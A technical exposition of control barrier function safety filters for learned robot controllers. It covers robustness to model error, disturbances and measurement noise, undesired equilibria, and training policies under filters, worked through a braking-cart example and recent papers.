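A filter with no Lipschitz constant can chatter, meaning that its command jumps back and forth at nearly every update. The switching filter does this when the policy keeps pushing the system towards the edge of the safe set, as the cart's policy does. Updating more often makes each excursion smaller but the jumps more frequent. The command can complete five cycles per second at 10 updates per second, and 500 at 1,000.

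A continuous filter can behave the same way if it is too steep for its sampling period. When the barrier inequality is active, one update multiplies h by roughly 1 − αT. If αT is between 1 and 2, this factor is negative, so h overshoots zero and swings back if the actuators are strong enough. If αT is above 2, the swings grow.

Liu and colleagues address abrupt commands with filtered barrier functions, which they introduced in March 2025. The safety filter no longer sets the machine's command u directly. It chooses an auxiliary input w, and u follows it through a low-pass filter, which smooths out rapid changes:

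du/dt = (w − u)/τ.

The actual command u becomes part of the state, and the original barrier inequality, which contains u, becomes a new barrier function that w has to protect. Two more barrier functions keep u within its limits. They also bound its rate of change:

−κ(u − u_min) ≤ du/dt ≤ κ(u_max − u).

The designer chooses κ. The cart's command ranges from −5 to +5, so it can change by at most 10κ per second.

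The drawback is that the machine reacts more slowly. If the cart is moving at 9 m/s and accelerating at 1 m/s² when it starts to brake, it needs 16.8 m to stop with κ = 1 per second, instead of 8.1 m. With κ = 10 per second it needs 9.2 m, slightly more than the distance available. The safe set has to shrink to allow for the longer stopping distance.

The method also adds a state variable for every actuator and several parameters to tune. It still solves a QP at each update, although with one actuator the inequalities reduce to an upper and a lower limit on w, so simple formulas can replace the solver. The proof assumes that some w always satisfies all the inequalities together. It also assumes that w itself is Lipschitz, so the original requirement has partly moved from the command to the auxiliary input. Because the proof is in continuous time, a sampled version still needs a margin for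 the held input.

In simulation, Liu and colleagues steered a unicycle around a round obstacle with a sampling period of 0.1 s. Their filter gave smoother commands than a standard high-order barrier filter. Adding a penalty on command changes to the standard filter's objective made its commands only a little smoother, and when the vehicle started at an angle of 15°, the QP became infeasible before the vehicle reached the goal.

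## Model error and disturbance

The safety proofs so far assume that the cart can brake at 5 m/s². Suppose the road is wet and the cart can brake at only 4 m/s², but the filter still assumes 5. The line-search filter calculates 0.9 m to spare, as before, and lets the cart coast for one period. It then applies full braking 8.1 m from the wall. From 9 m/s the cart now needs 81/8 ≈ 10.1 m to stop, so it hits the wall at about 4 m/s. The computer evaluated the formula correctly, but the guarantee failed because it assumed the wrong braking rate.

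At the start, the cart needed 10.1 m to stop but had only 9 m, so even immediate full braking would have ended in an impact at 3 m/s, and coasting made the impact worse. The filter should have started braking more than a metre earlier.

### Where the errors enter

Let w be a disturbance that adds to the rate of change of the state. The inequality that really has to hold is then

∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u + w) + αh(x) ≥ 0

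for a command u that the actuators can deliver. The filter evaluates it with a model of f and g, a measured state, an assumed disturbance (often zero) and a function h that somebody designed or trained. Any of these can be wrong.

If the dynamics model is wrong, the filter uses the wrong f and g. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) tests this on a vehicle moving at 4 m/s through 16 obstacle layouts, with models that assume a friction coefficient of 1.0. When the true value was 0.85, the planner was unsafe in three layouts without the filter and in none with it. At 0.70, it was unsafe in seven without the filter and in one with it, but with only 16 layouts this difference falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). This filter coped with a 30% loss of grip, whereas the cart's filter fails at 20%. One reason is that it keeps an extra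 margin from the edge of its safe set, while the cart's filter lets the cart go right up to the edge.

A wrong model can also make a controller too conservative. In *LBA-CBF*, AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues (2026) drove a small race car with a predictive controller subject to a barrier constraint. The controller's fixed tyre model came from tests on rubber tyres. On slippery plastic tyres, the controller was so conservative that the car strayed from the track and crashed. The car also crashed on rubber tyres, when it sped up and slowed down irregularly. The same controller with a continually updated model completed six laps on plastic tyres and five on rubber.

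A disturbance beyond the assumed bound adds a term ∇h·w that the filter has left out or underestimated. AL-Sunni and colleagues also flew a Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadrotor, past an obstacle while a fan pushed it towards the obstacle. With a fixed model in the filter, the quadrotor crossed h = 0 in six of eight flights. In a separate hover test, it crashed into the obstacle after about 8 s. Their adaptive filter kept h non-negative in all eight flights, but that result is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 31%.

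An error in the measured state affects every term, because the filter evaluates h, its gradient and the dynamics at the wrong x. Wabersich and colleagues assume direct measurements of the state, so their survey does not cover this problem. In hardware tests with a ground robot, *ORN-CBF* (2025) found that the learned barrier function occasionally dipped slightly below zero because of measurement noise and model mismatch, but a small buffer zone prevented collisions.

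Weaker actuators reduce g or the range of available commands. The cart's braking rate also appears in h, so its safe set is too large on the wet road. In the filter's model, full braking holds h constant, but on the wet road at 9 m/s, h falls at 1.8 m/s. An unknown payload has a similar effect on a quadrotor. If it adds 30% to the mass, the same thrust produces 23% less acceleration.

Finally, a learned safe set can contain unsafe states, as the bicycle-model test showed. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) rules out the crudest of these errors by construction. Its network learns a non-negative correction, which the filter subtracts from the distance to the nearest obstacle to get h. However wrong the network is, the predicted safe set can't overlap an obstacle that the robot has detected. It can still contain states from which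 a collision is inevitable. For the cart at 9 m/s, the right correction is 8.1 m. If the network outputs 7 m, the filter will treat a cart 7.5 m from the wall as safe.

### Subtracting the worst case

If the designer knows that the disturbance is never larger than W, its effect on dh/dt is at worst −‖∇h‖·W. A robust barrier filter subtracts this in advance:

∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) − ‖∇h(x)‖·W ≥ −αh(x).

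Like the margin for the held command, the new term doesn't contain u, so the half-space formula still applies. The stored-action filter by Kostelac and colleagues has no such term for gusts.

Suppose wind can accelerate the cart towards the wall by up to 0.5 m/s². The wind acts only on the speed, so the term is (v/5) × 0.5, which is 0.9 m/s when v = 9 m/s. With α = 5, the filter brakes at 3 m/s² instead of 2.5 m/s².

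At the edge of the set, however, the cart would need to brake at 5.5 m/s², which the brakes can't deliver. The designer therefore has to shrink the set as well as subtract a term from the inequality. Against the wind, the cart can count on a net braking rate of only 4.5 m/s², so the safe set becomes d ≥ v²/9. At 9 m and 9 m/s, the cart is exactly on the edge of this set and has to brake fully at once. It has to brake this early on calm days too, because the filter has no information about whether the wind is blowing.

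### Letting the violation grow with the disturbance

The robust filter guarantees nothing if the wind exceeds W. Input-to-state safety gives a weaker guarantee that degrades gradually. It allows the state to leave the safe set, but only by an amount that depends on the size of the disturbance.

Assume that the disturbance acts through the actuators, so that the machine receives u + δ instead of u. As before, let a = −g(x)ᵀ∇h(x). The filter demands

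dh/dt ≥ −αh + ‖a‖²/ε,

where dh/dt is the value without the disturbance and ε is a positive number that the designer chooses. If δ is never larger than D, it can lower dh/dt by at most ‖a‖D. The true rate therefore satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −αh + ‖a‖²/ε − ‖a‖D ≥ −αh − εD²/4.

The last step holds for any value of ‖a‖, since ‖a‖²/ε − ‖a‖D is smallest at ‖a‖ = εD/2. If h starts non-negative, it can never fall below −εD²/(4α).

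For the cart with α = 5, ε = 5 and D = 1, the limit is −0.25 m. Halving the disturbance reduces the violation to a quarter, about 6 cm. In the present state, the filter brakes only slightly harder, at 2.86 m/s² instead of 2.5. The filter can run without a value for D, but a designer needs one to turn the result into a safety distance, for example to place a virtual wall 25 cm in front of the real one.

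The bound of 25 cm does not apply on the wet road, even though the road looks like a disturbance of D = 1, since a command of −5 produces −4. The proof assumes that the actuators can deliver whatever braking the filter commands. At the edge of the set at 9 m/s, the filter would command 5.36 m/s² of braking, which is more than the wet road allows.

*Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies the idea to a simulated humanoid whose model doesn't match the robot. The filter kept the distance between the feet positive during walking, whereas they overlapped by more than 3 cm without it. This is evidence that the filter works under mismatch, but the comparison doesn't show how much the extra term contributes, because an ordinary barrier filter might also have kept the feet apart.

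### Errors in the measured state

A measurement-robust barrier filter requires the inequality to hold at every state that could have produced the measurement. Suppose the true state is within a distance e of the measured state x̂. Lipschitz constants limit how much each term can differ between the two, which gives the condition

∇h(x̂)·(f(x̂) + g(x̂)u) + αh(x̂) ≥ e·(L₁ + αL_h + L₂‖u‖).

Here L₁, L_h and L₂ are the Lipschitz constants of ∇h·f, h and ∇h·g. For the cart they are 1, 2.24 and 0.2. With e = 0.1 and α = 5, the right-hand side is 1.22 + 0.02|u|, and the filter brakes at 3.2 m/s² instead of 2.5. Full braking satisfies the condition only if the cart has at least 0.26 m to spare.

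The size of the command, ‖u‖, appears on the right because an error in the state also makes the effect of the command uncertain. With several actuators, this term makes the flat boundary of the safe commands curved. A lightweight filter can replace ‖u‖ with its largest possible value, which makes the boundary flat again and the filter only slightly more conservative here.

The designer has to know e. A distance sensor's data sheet may give it, but a neural network that interprets camera images has no data sheet. If the network can place the wall 3 m too far away, then e = 3 and the cart needs 7.9 m to spare before the condition allows even full braking, which is too large a margin to be useful in practice.

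### Estimating the disturbance

A disturbance observer compares the measured motion with the model's prediction and treats the difference as the disturbance. A simple version smooths this difference:

dŵ/dt = ω(w − ŵ),

where w stands for the measured difference, ŵ is the estimate and ω determines how fast the estimate follows. The filter adds ŵ to its model and subtracts a worst-case term only for the remaining error, which is much smaller than W if the observer works well.

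After a sudden gust, the error decays as e^(−ωt). At ω = 33 per second, 37% of it is left after 30 ms and 5% after 91 ms. If the disturbance changes steadily at a rate of up to r, the error settles at no more than r/ω. The designer therefore needs to know a limit on how fast the disturbance changes and on the size of any jumps. A higher ω reduces the error but passes more sensor noise into the estimate.

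AL-Sunni and colleagues compared such methods in a simulation where a quadrotor had to descend through five gates, each 0.84 m wide. The sideways wind reversed abruptly three times during the descent, and an unknown payload added 30% to the quadrotor's mass. They tested each filter from the same 26 random starting points.

| Filter | Safe | Reached the goal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| True model | 100% | 100% | 100% |
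| Best match from a bank of models | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Robust adaptive | 88% | 100% | 88% |
| L1 adaptive | 69% | 92% | 62% |
| Disturbance observer | 62% | 100% | 62% |
| Worst-case term | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed model | 46% | 0% | 0% |

The filter with the worst-case term was safe only because the quadrotor climbed out of the arena within 0.35 s and never came back. With the disturbance observer, the quadrotor always reached the goal but collided in 10 of the 26 runs.

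The payload probably explains much of this. The observer treats every error as an added force, but a payload changes the effect of the command. If the cart's brakes deliver only 80% of every command, a command of −2.5 m/s² slows the cart at 2 m/s², and the observer reports a disturbance of 0.5 m/s². The filter then calculates that full braking will deliver 4.5 m/s², although the true value is 4 m/s².

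Every collision by the three adaptive baselines (the observer and two other adaptive filters) followed an update at which no allowed command satisfied the inequalities. The software then applied the nominal controller's command, which steered straight for the goal and ignored obstacles. A proper backup controller might have prevented some of these collisions, so the table probably makes the estimates look weaker than they are.

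### Keeping every plausible model

The bank of models is AL-Sunni and colleagues' own method. It contains thousands of candidate models with different winds, drag coefficients and payloads. At every update, the computer adds up each model's squared prediction errors over the last few transitions, five in the simulation. It keeps every model j with

E_j ≤ E_min + η,

where E_j is this sum, E_min is the lowest sum in the bank and η is a tolerance. The filter's command has to satisfy the barrier inequality for all the models it keeps. With η = 0 that is normally just the best match, and with a large enough η it is the whole bank, which makes the filter fully robust. Raising η from 0 to 0.05 increased the median closest distance to an obstacle from 16.7 to 26.7 cm. Updating 11,341 models took less than a millisecond on a laptop processor.

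The guarantee requires the bank to contain a model that doesn't overestimate safety relative to the true dynamics, and η to be large enough to keep that model. The filter can't calculate how large η must be, so AL-Sunni and colleagues choose it by experiment.

The wet road example shows why the tolerance η matters. A model with maximum braking of 4 m/s² predicts the same motion as one with 5 m/s² while the cart coasts, and also when it brakes gently, because the tyres still grip. The first evidence comes with full braking, when it is too late. A disturbance observer would also detect no disturbance until then. A filter that keeps every model that fits the data would still have the 4 m/s² model, and would brake early enough for both. But noise could make either model fit slightly better, so with η = 0 the filter might drop the 4 m/s² model.

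### Margins that adapt to past errors

Another approach adjusts the margin directly. At each update, the filter predicts h one period ahead and requires the prediction to satisfy the barrier condition by a margin c. It then measures how far the true h fell short of the prediction. For the wet cart under full braking at 9 m/s, the shortfall is 0.18 m per period.

Adaptive conformal methods raise c after a shortfall larger than c and lower it otherwise. Quantile tracking, a simple version, uses the update

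c_new = c + k(Z − p),

where Z is 1 if the shortfall exceeded the margin and 0 if not, p is the target error rate and k sets the step size. Adding up N updates shows that the share of errors is p plus (c_N − c_0)/(kN), where c_0 and c_N are the first and last margins. As long as the margin stays bounded, this second part disappears over time and the error rate approaches p. The argument needs no model of the disturbance.

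But the result applies only to the long-run average. The cart reaches the wall in about 19 updates, so p = 10% corresponds to a target of about two errors. Both could occur in the last 0.2 s, when the cart has no distance left to absorb them.

In *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026) aim to limit the risk at every step. The filter starts with a large margin the designer knows is safe, and switches to a smaller one only after collecting enough evidence for it. In their example, each candidate margin has a score that starts at 1. The computer multiplies the score by 1.05 after an update in which the margin was large enough and by 0.55 after one in which it wasn't. If the true risk is always at least 10%, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so a score of 20 is good evidence that the risk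 was below 10% at some point.

Reaching 20 takes 62 successes in a row. That is 6.2 s for the cart, three times as long as its trip, so the evidence would have to come from earlier trips. A low risk in the past doesn't guarantee a low risk now, so Trakas and colleagues add a bound on how much the risk can have grown. The bound uses Lipschitz constants for changes in the state and the command, plus a limit on how much the disturbance may have changed.

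The test used a simulated robot in a maze, with a risk limit of 30% per step. Quantile tracking exceeded this limit at some point in 65.5% of the runs, and adaptive conformal inference, a related method, did so in 99.5%. With the certified margins, no run exceeded the limit, so the true share of runs that would exceed it is below 1.5% at 95% confidence. The average trip took 54.4 s with the large initial margin, 51.2 s with quantile tracking and 51.3 s with the best version of the certified margins, which used detailed knowledge of the obstacles and the disturbance. A simpler version with one set of constants for all margins hardly ever reduced the margin and also took 54.4 s.

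The guarantee is also weaker than it may sound. With a 30% risk per step and the error level used in one of the tests, the paper's bound on the probability of leaving the safe set reaches 100% after five steps with a certified margin. To keep the combined risk of the cart's 19 updates below 5%, each update's risk would have to be below 0.27%. Even at the fastest possible rate, the score would need about 1,110 updates without an error, or nearly two minutes of driving.

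### Bounding unknown dynamics with data

If nobody has a model, recorded measurements can take its place, provided that a Lipschitz constant says how far each one applies. Suppose the state x_k once changed at the rate r_k under the command u_k. The Lipschitz bound from the interpolation filter then limits the rate at the present state x under any command u:

‖f(x) + g(x)u − r_k‖ ≤ L·‖x − x_k‖ + G·‖u − u_k‖,

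where L and G are the constants for changes in the state and the command. Say the cart braked fully on the wet road at 8.5 m/s and slowed at 4 m/s². With L = 1, full braking at the same place at 9 m/s must slow it at between 3.5 and 4.5 m/s². A filter that assumes 3.5 is safe without any model of the tyres.

*Safety-Critical Control Synthesis for Unknown Sampled-Data Systems via Control Barrier Functions* (Niu, Zhang and Clark, 2021) uses this bound to build a filter that also covers the time between updates. Recorded data give only the average rate over a sampling period, so the method adds a term for the resulting error, which shrinks with the period. The filter then requires the barrier inequality to hold for every possible rate, with a further margin for the motion during the next period.

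This further margin is far too large. Even with perfect data and a very short sampling period, it contains the term 2L_h‖r‖, where r is the state's current rate of change. For the cart under full braking, ‖r‖ = 10.3 and the term is 46 m/s, while αh is 4.5 m/s with α = 5. At the edge of any safe set, where h = 0, the condition can hold only if the state isn't changing.

The term comes from a crude step in the proof, which allows the gradient of h to reverse completely within one period. A Lipschitz constant for the gradient fixes this. The cart's gradient changes by at most 0.2 per unit of movement, and the state moves by at most 1.12 per period, so the term falls from 46 to 2.3 m/s and vanishes as the period shrinks. (The published theorem also omits a factor, the state's fastest rate of change, from one part of the sampling margin, although the preceding lemmas imply it.)

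Niu and colleagues tested their filter on a simulated DC motor with 200 recorded trajectories. It kept the rotor current within its limits and left a wider margin than a filter that knew the model. Niu's filter solves two convex problems at each update, so it isn't lightweight.

The method in *Safety-Constrained Learning and Control using Scarce Data and Reciprocal Barriers* (Verginis, Djeumou and Topcu, 2021) uses only data from the current trip and needs no solver. As in Lipschitz interpolation, each measurement gives an interval for the unknown dynamics at the present state. Suppose drag slows the cart by 0.40 m/s² at 8 m/s and by 0.52 m/s² at 9.5 m/s, with a Lipschitz constant of 0.1 per second. At 9 m/s, the first measurement allows values from 0.30 to 0.50 m/s² and the second from 0.47 to 0.57 m/s², so the drag must be between 0.47 and 0.50 m/s².

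If the intervals do not overlap, the constant is too low. This would happen with a constant of 0.05 instead of 0.1, which gives intervals of 0.35 to 0.45 and 0.495 to 0.545. The constant may still be too low even if the intervals overlap.

From these intervals, Verginis and colleagues calculate an estimate ĝ of the effect of the command. Their control law, here with the barrier 1/h, is

u = u_p + κ·(σ(h)/h²)·ĝᵀ∇h/‖ĝᵀ∇h‖².

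The function h combines position and velocity, κ is a positive constant, and σ rises from 0 to 1 as the state approaches the edge of the safe set. The correction pushes the machine back inside and grows without limit as h approaches zero. The proof requires the error in ĝ to be small compared with ĝ. For a machine with one actuator, this mainly means that the filter's model must have the correct direction for the command's effect.

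That requirement is very weak, and brakes that deliver 80% of each command satisfy it. But the proof puts no limit on the size of the command. On the wet road the tyres can't exceed 4 m/s² however large the command is, so the law would not keep the cart safe. The law also needs acceleration measurements, and its computation grows with the square of the number of data points.

Neither method covers dynamics that change over time. The Lipschitz constant limits only how much the dynamics vary from one state to another, so a braking test on a dry road gives no bound on braking at the same place after rain. The short window of AL-Sunni and colleagues helps because it drops old measurements after a few updates, but this leaves fewer measurements to narrow the choice of models.

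### When nobody knows the constants

Kim and Kim object that Lipschitz constants, partial models and precomputed safe policies are "rarely available in the black-box settings". The objection is fair, since a designer who doesn't know the dynamics usually doesn't know how fast they vary either, and Lipschitz constants estimated from data tend to be too low.

One reply is that an upper bound on the constant is enough. Verginis and colleagues require bounds only within the working region, and engineers can often derive them from masses, motor ratings and the laws of motion. A loose bound keeps the guarantee but makes the data less useful. With a constant of 1 instead of 0.1, the two drag measurements would only place the drag between 0.02 and 1.02 m/s².

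Some methods replace the Lipschitz constant with another assumption. AL-Sunni and colleagues assume that their bank of models includes a sufficiently pessimistic one, and Trakas and colleagues assume an initial margin that is both safe and achievable everywhere. Either assumption may be easier to justify than a Lipschitz constant. For example, an engineer who doesn't know how a tyre's grip varies with speed may still know that it never falls below a certain value.

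Kim and Kim's learned filter needs none of these. It also performed well on a hybrid system, which has no finite Lipschitz constant because its state can jump. The filter may be the best option for a true black box, but its proof doesn't cover the trained networks.

### When no command passes

Larger margins protect against larger errors, but they allow the machine to operate in fewer states. The following table shows this for a disturbance of up to W that pushes the cart towards the wall.

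| W | Braking the cart can rely on | Stopping distance from 9 m/s | Top speed 9 m from the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 m/s² | 8.1 m | 9.5 m/s |
| 0.5 m/s² | 4.5 m/s² | 9.0 m | 9.0 m/s |
| 1 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 10.1 m | 8.5 m/s |
| 2 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 13.5 m | 7.3 m/s |
| 4 m/s² | 1 m/s² | 40.5 m | 4.2 m/s |
| 5 m/s² | 0 | none | 0 |

If the designer keeps the original safe set and only adds a margin, there are more states in which no command passes the filter. Trakas and colleagues require h at the next update, minus the margin c, to be at least (1 − γ)h, where γ is between 0 and 1. In the dry-road model, full braking can at best hold h constant, so c can be at most γh. With γ = 0.5 and h = 0.9 m, that limit is 0.45 m. At the edge of the set, where h = 0, no positive margin is possible, so the safe initial margin that their method relies on doesn't exist for this set. The designer would again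 need a more cautious h.

If a filter has slack variables, a rise in how often it uses them can at least be a sign that the model no longer fits. In the friction tests of *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, the filter used slack in 0.16% of steps with the correct friction, 1.4% at a coefficient of 0.85 and 1.0% at 0.70.

Whatever the method, the designer has to decide what the filter does when no command passes. On the wet road, 9 m from the wall, full braking still leads to an impact at 3 m/s. Using the learned policy's command instead, as the quadrotor software fell back on its nominal controller, would raise the impact speed to almost 10 m/s.

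## How the filter changes what the learned policy does

A filter can keep a machine safe and still stop it from doing its job. If the cart's policy always commands +1 m/s², the filter brings the cart to rest at the wall and holds it there. Adding the filter changes the closed loop, so a policy that works well alone may stall, circle or press against a constraint when filtered.

### A vehicle stuck behind a pillar

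For example, a computer might directly set the velocity of a small vehicle on an open floor. The vehicle's goal is the point (0, 0), with distances in metres, and a round pillar with a radius of 1 m is centred at (3, 0). When the vehicle is at (x, y), the policy commands the velocity (−x, −y), so from (9, 0) it sets off towards the goal at 9 m/s, with the pillar in its way.

Let h be the distance to the pillar's surface, so that the barrier inequality limits the speed towards the pillar to αh. With α = 5, the filter intervenes at x = 5 and slows the vehicle to a standstill against the pillar at (4, 0). The policy still commands 4 m/s towards the goal, but this velocity points straight into the pillar, so the filter removes all of it and leaves no sideways motion.

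This standstill is unstable. When the vehicle is at an angle θ around the pillar from (4, 0), the filtered command moves it along the surface, away from that point, at 3 sin θ m/s. A vehicle that arrives 1 mm off centre takes about 2.5 s to get a quarter of the way round, then continues to the goal. Sensor noise alone would eventually free a vehicle that had stopped.

Now suppose training produces a policy that returns to the centre line quickly, with the command (−x, −6y). Without the pillar, it still reaches the goal from anywhere. With the pillar and the filter, the speed along the surface becomes (3 − 5 cos θ) sin θ, which is negative for angles below 53°. Any vehicle that touches the pillar within 53° of (4, 0) therefore slides to that point and stays there. A vehicle that starts 3 m to the side, at (9, 3), is only 9 cm from the centre line when the filter intervenes, so it gets stuck.

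Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, give the general condition for such a standstill, which they call an undesired equilibrium. Let k(x) be the policy's command and G the matrix of weights in the filter's cost. The filtered system stalls at a state away from the goal exactly when h = 0 there and

f(x) + g(x)k(x) = δ·g(x)G⁻¹g(x)ᵀ∇h(x) for some δ < 0.

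The left side is the motion the policy would cause, and the right side points directly against the filter's correction. The condition doesn't contain α, and replacing h with another valid barrier function for the same safe set doesn't change the solutions. Changing α only changes how abruptly the vehicle comes to a standstill.

If the designer halves the penalty weight on sideways corrections, the filter pushes the vehicle sideways more strongly, and the stall at (4, 0) becomes unstable again. Reducing the policy's sideways gain from 6 to below 4 also makes the stall unstable.

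No such tuning removes every undesired equilibrium. For a planar system with one bounded obstacle, Mestres and colleagues prove that the number of undesired equilibria is odd and that the unstable ones outnumber the stable ones by one, leaving aside borderline cases. The first policy has one undesired equilibrium, which is unstable. The second has a stable one at (4, 0) and unstable ones at 53° on either side.

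### Circling and running away

A flat constraint can create a whole line of states where the system stands still. One example by Mestres and colleagues amounts to a cart that may not reverse on the stretch between 1 and 2 m beyond its goal. If the cart overshoots and stops there, the filter blocks every command to go back. This happens with any stabilising linear policy, any α and any weights.

The filter can also make the system circle forever. In a three-dimensional example, a ball of radius 1 sits 2 units from the goal. Without a filter, the state spirals in to the goal, and its two sideways coordinates shrink six times as fast as the forward one. With the filter, the state can travel round a circle on the ball's surface every 6.3 s. The example proves that limit cycles exist, but this one is unstable, so a real machine would be unlikely to stay on it. A state slightly nearer the front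 of the ball slides to a stop there, and one slightly further back escapes.

Some constraints force the state to grow without limit. Suppose a cart's goal is at position 0 and a rule requires its speed in m/s to be at least its position in metres minus 1. The cart can stand still at the goal without breaking the rule. But at 2 m it must move away at 1 m/s or more, which raises the required speed further, and after 5 s it is at least 149 m from the goal. This happens under every controller that obeys the rule, so the cause is the safe set rather than the filter. Mestres and colleagues show that such a set exists for every linear system with fewer actuators than state variables.

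For bounded obstacles, a large enough α ensures that trajectories starting in any chosen bounded region stay bounded. In the plane, a large α also rules out limit cycles. These results hold for a filter that acts continuously. With the cart's sampling period of 0.1 s, an α above 10 risks overshooting the edge of the safe set, so a designer may not be able to use an α as large as these results require.

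### Tuning the policy and the filter together

Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, tune the policy's gains, α and the filter's weights together. They simulate the filtered system from many starting points and adjust the parameters to reduce its distance from the goal, both along the way and at the end. Each update also keeps the unfiltered policy stable, so engineers can stop training at any point and still have a stabilising policy.

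They tested the method on a planar vehicle with direct velocity control and a linear policy, as in the pillar example:

- Inside a disc-shaped safe set, the initial design had two undesired equilibria, one of them stable. After training, none appeared.
- With one round obstacle, some trajectories initially ended at a stable standstill. After training, all of them reached the goal. The pattern suggested that one unstable equilibrium remained, which is the best possible result.
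- With five elliptical obstacles in a box, there were initially three stable equilibria and one unstable one. After training, the remaining equilibria were all unstable, and every sampled trajectory reached the goal.

This is good evidence that joint tuning can remove traps, but the method doesn't prove that none is left, because a small trap could lie between the sampled starting points. The experiments also cover only linear policies on the simplest possible vehicle, and a neural network could stall in more complicated ways.

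### Three ways to train

The simplest approach is to train the policy without the filter and add the filter only at deployment. A second is to include the filter during training, so that the policy learns from the results of the corrected commands. A third also passes gradients through the filter, so that the training algorithm can calculate how a change in the policy's parameters affects the corrected command.

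*Safety Filtering While Training*, by Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, compares the first two approaches on a simulated quadrotor following a figure of eight. They used a predictive filter, so the computing times don't represent those of a lightweight filter. The highest possible return (the total reward for a flight) was 250. When training with the filter, they also started every episode in a state the filter could keep safe, and subtracted a penalty from the reward proportional to the square of each correction.

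| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps with a violation | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% | 2.3 ms |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% | 2.8 ms |
| Filter, correction penalty 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% | 11.6 ms |
| Filter, correction penalty 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% | 13.5 ms |

The filter almost eliminated violations during training. Its advantage in the final return is less clear, because penalising violations without any filter gave 10 of the 14 extra points, and the standard deviations of the returns ranged from about 14 to 17. On a real quadrotor, where the maximum was 375, the policy trained with the filter scored 316.1. Without the filter, training gave a score of 311.7 with a penalty for violations and 263.5 without one.

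The return of 31.2 shows how dependent a policy can become on its filter. In the cart's current state, the optimisation-based filter changes accelerations of +1, +3 and +5 m/s² all to 0. All three earn the same reward, so training does not favour the mildest. The correction penalty changes this by penalising larger corrections more. With a penalty weight of 10, the quadrotor policy had the same average score with and without the filter, but it still violated constraints when unfiltered.

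Passing gradients through the filter runs into the same problem. When one inequality is active, differentiating the half-space formula with respect to the policy's command gives the matrix

I − aaᵀ/‖a‖²,

where I is the identity matrix. This matrix removes any change in the direction of a. For a cart with one actuator it is zero, so the gradient at that step contains no information about how the policy should change its command. A cart that can also accelerate sideways still gets a gradient for the sideways part. Gradients over a whole trajectory help further, because the policy's earlier commands determine where the filter intervenes.

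*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also uses the same filter in training and deployment, for robots playing a competitive game. The filter takes a fixed number of gradient steps to search for a command that is close to the policy's and that a learned safety function accepts. If it finds none, it uses a fallback policy. The paper argues that policies trained this way learn strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides.

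### What "optimal" means under a filter

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that filtering need not reduce the performance a policy can eventually reach. "Optimal" here means the highest expected discounted return among all policies that avoid failure with probability 1. An unsafe policy may score higher.

The theorem assumes a perfect filter, which meets two conditions in every state of the largest invariant set. Its output always keeps the next state in that set, and it leaves every command that would do so unchanged. Write φ(x, u) for the filter's output and Q(x, u) for the reward of a command plus the best discounted return afterwards. Since the filter can output every safe command and no others,

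max over all u of Q(x, φ(x, u)) = max over safe u of Q(x, u).

The best return in the filtered environment therefore equals the best safe return in the original one. The filtered environment is also an ordinary learning problem with fixed rules, so an algorithm's convergence guarantee still applies if its other conditions, such as sufficient exploration, are met.

The theorem doesn't depend on which safe command replaces an unsafe one. For the cart, a filter that replaces +1 with 0 and one that replaces it with −5 are both perfect, because both pass every command from −5 to 0. A policy trained with the second filter can learn to output 0 itself. The barrier-function filter with α = 1 is not perfect, because it rejects every command above −4.5 even though coasting is safe. For such a filter, the same proof shows only that training can find the best policy among those the filter permits.

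If reaching the goal earned more reward than stalling behind the pillar, an optimal policy would not stall there. It would pick a side to pass on, so its command would jump at the centre line. The theorem allows such jumps. But if the policy and the filter both have finite Lipschitz constants, the filtered command is continuous, and there is still at least one point where the motion stops.

### The benchmark results

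Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated two-wheeled robot in Safety Gymnasium, a standard benchmark. In the first task, the robot had to reach a goal among four pillars. In the second, it had to drive fast along a circle inside a square wall. They trained five policies with each method on each task, for 100,000 steps in the first and 150,000 in the second.

One filter simulated each command, followed by up to 100 steps of a learned fallback policy, and allowed the command only if the robot came safely to rest. Policies trained with this filter had no violations in either task. Another filter needed less computation because it used a neural network's estimate of safety. It allowed some violations, but fewer than ordinary reinforcement learning or constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits violations on average.

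The paper reports returns as curves rather than numbers. In the goal task, both filters matched ordinary reinforcement learning, while CPO needed far more steps to catch up. In the circle task, the policies trained with the simulating filter clearly beat all the others, probably because the filter kept them from wasting training steps on crashes into the wall.

The count of zero violations excludes any during the filter's training. The fallback policy and the safety estimate took 2 million steps of reinforcement learning, 13 to 20 times as many as the task policies, and learning to recognise failure this way normally involves many crashes. The simulating filter also had access to an exact simulator. On a real robot, crashes could cause damage and the model would be inexact. Engineers could, however, reuse one filter for many tasks.

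### Why earlier work found a cost

Oh and colleagues cite several earlier papers for the view that hard constraints interfere with learning and limit performance. Other papers report that policies trained without a filter chatter and keep outputting unsafe commands once one is added. These findings don't contradict the theorem, because its assumptions exclude the usual causes, which are a filter that is too restrictive, a policy that never trained with the filter, and training that stopped too early. The theorem gives no bound on how long training takes.

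Some comparisons also count performance lost to the constraint as an effect of the filter. In the quadrotor test, the allowed region was 5% smaller than the figure of eight, so no safe policy could follow the whole path. The best unfiltered policy scored 229.0 while breaking the constraints, and the best filtered one scored 214.1. Part of that gap is unavoidable because a safe policy must stay inside the region. Adding the filter only after training lowered the score further, to 200.2, but better training can recover that loss.

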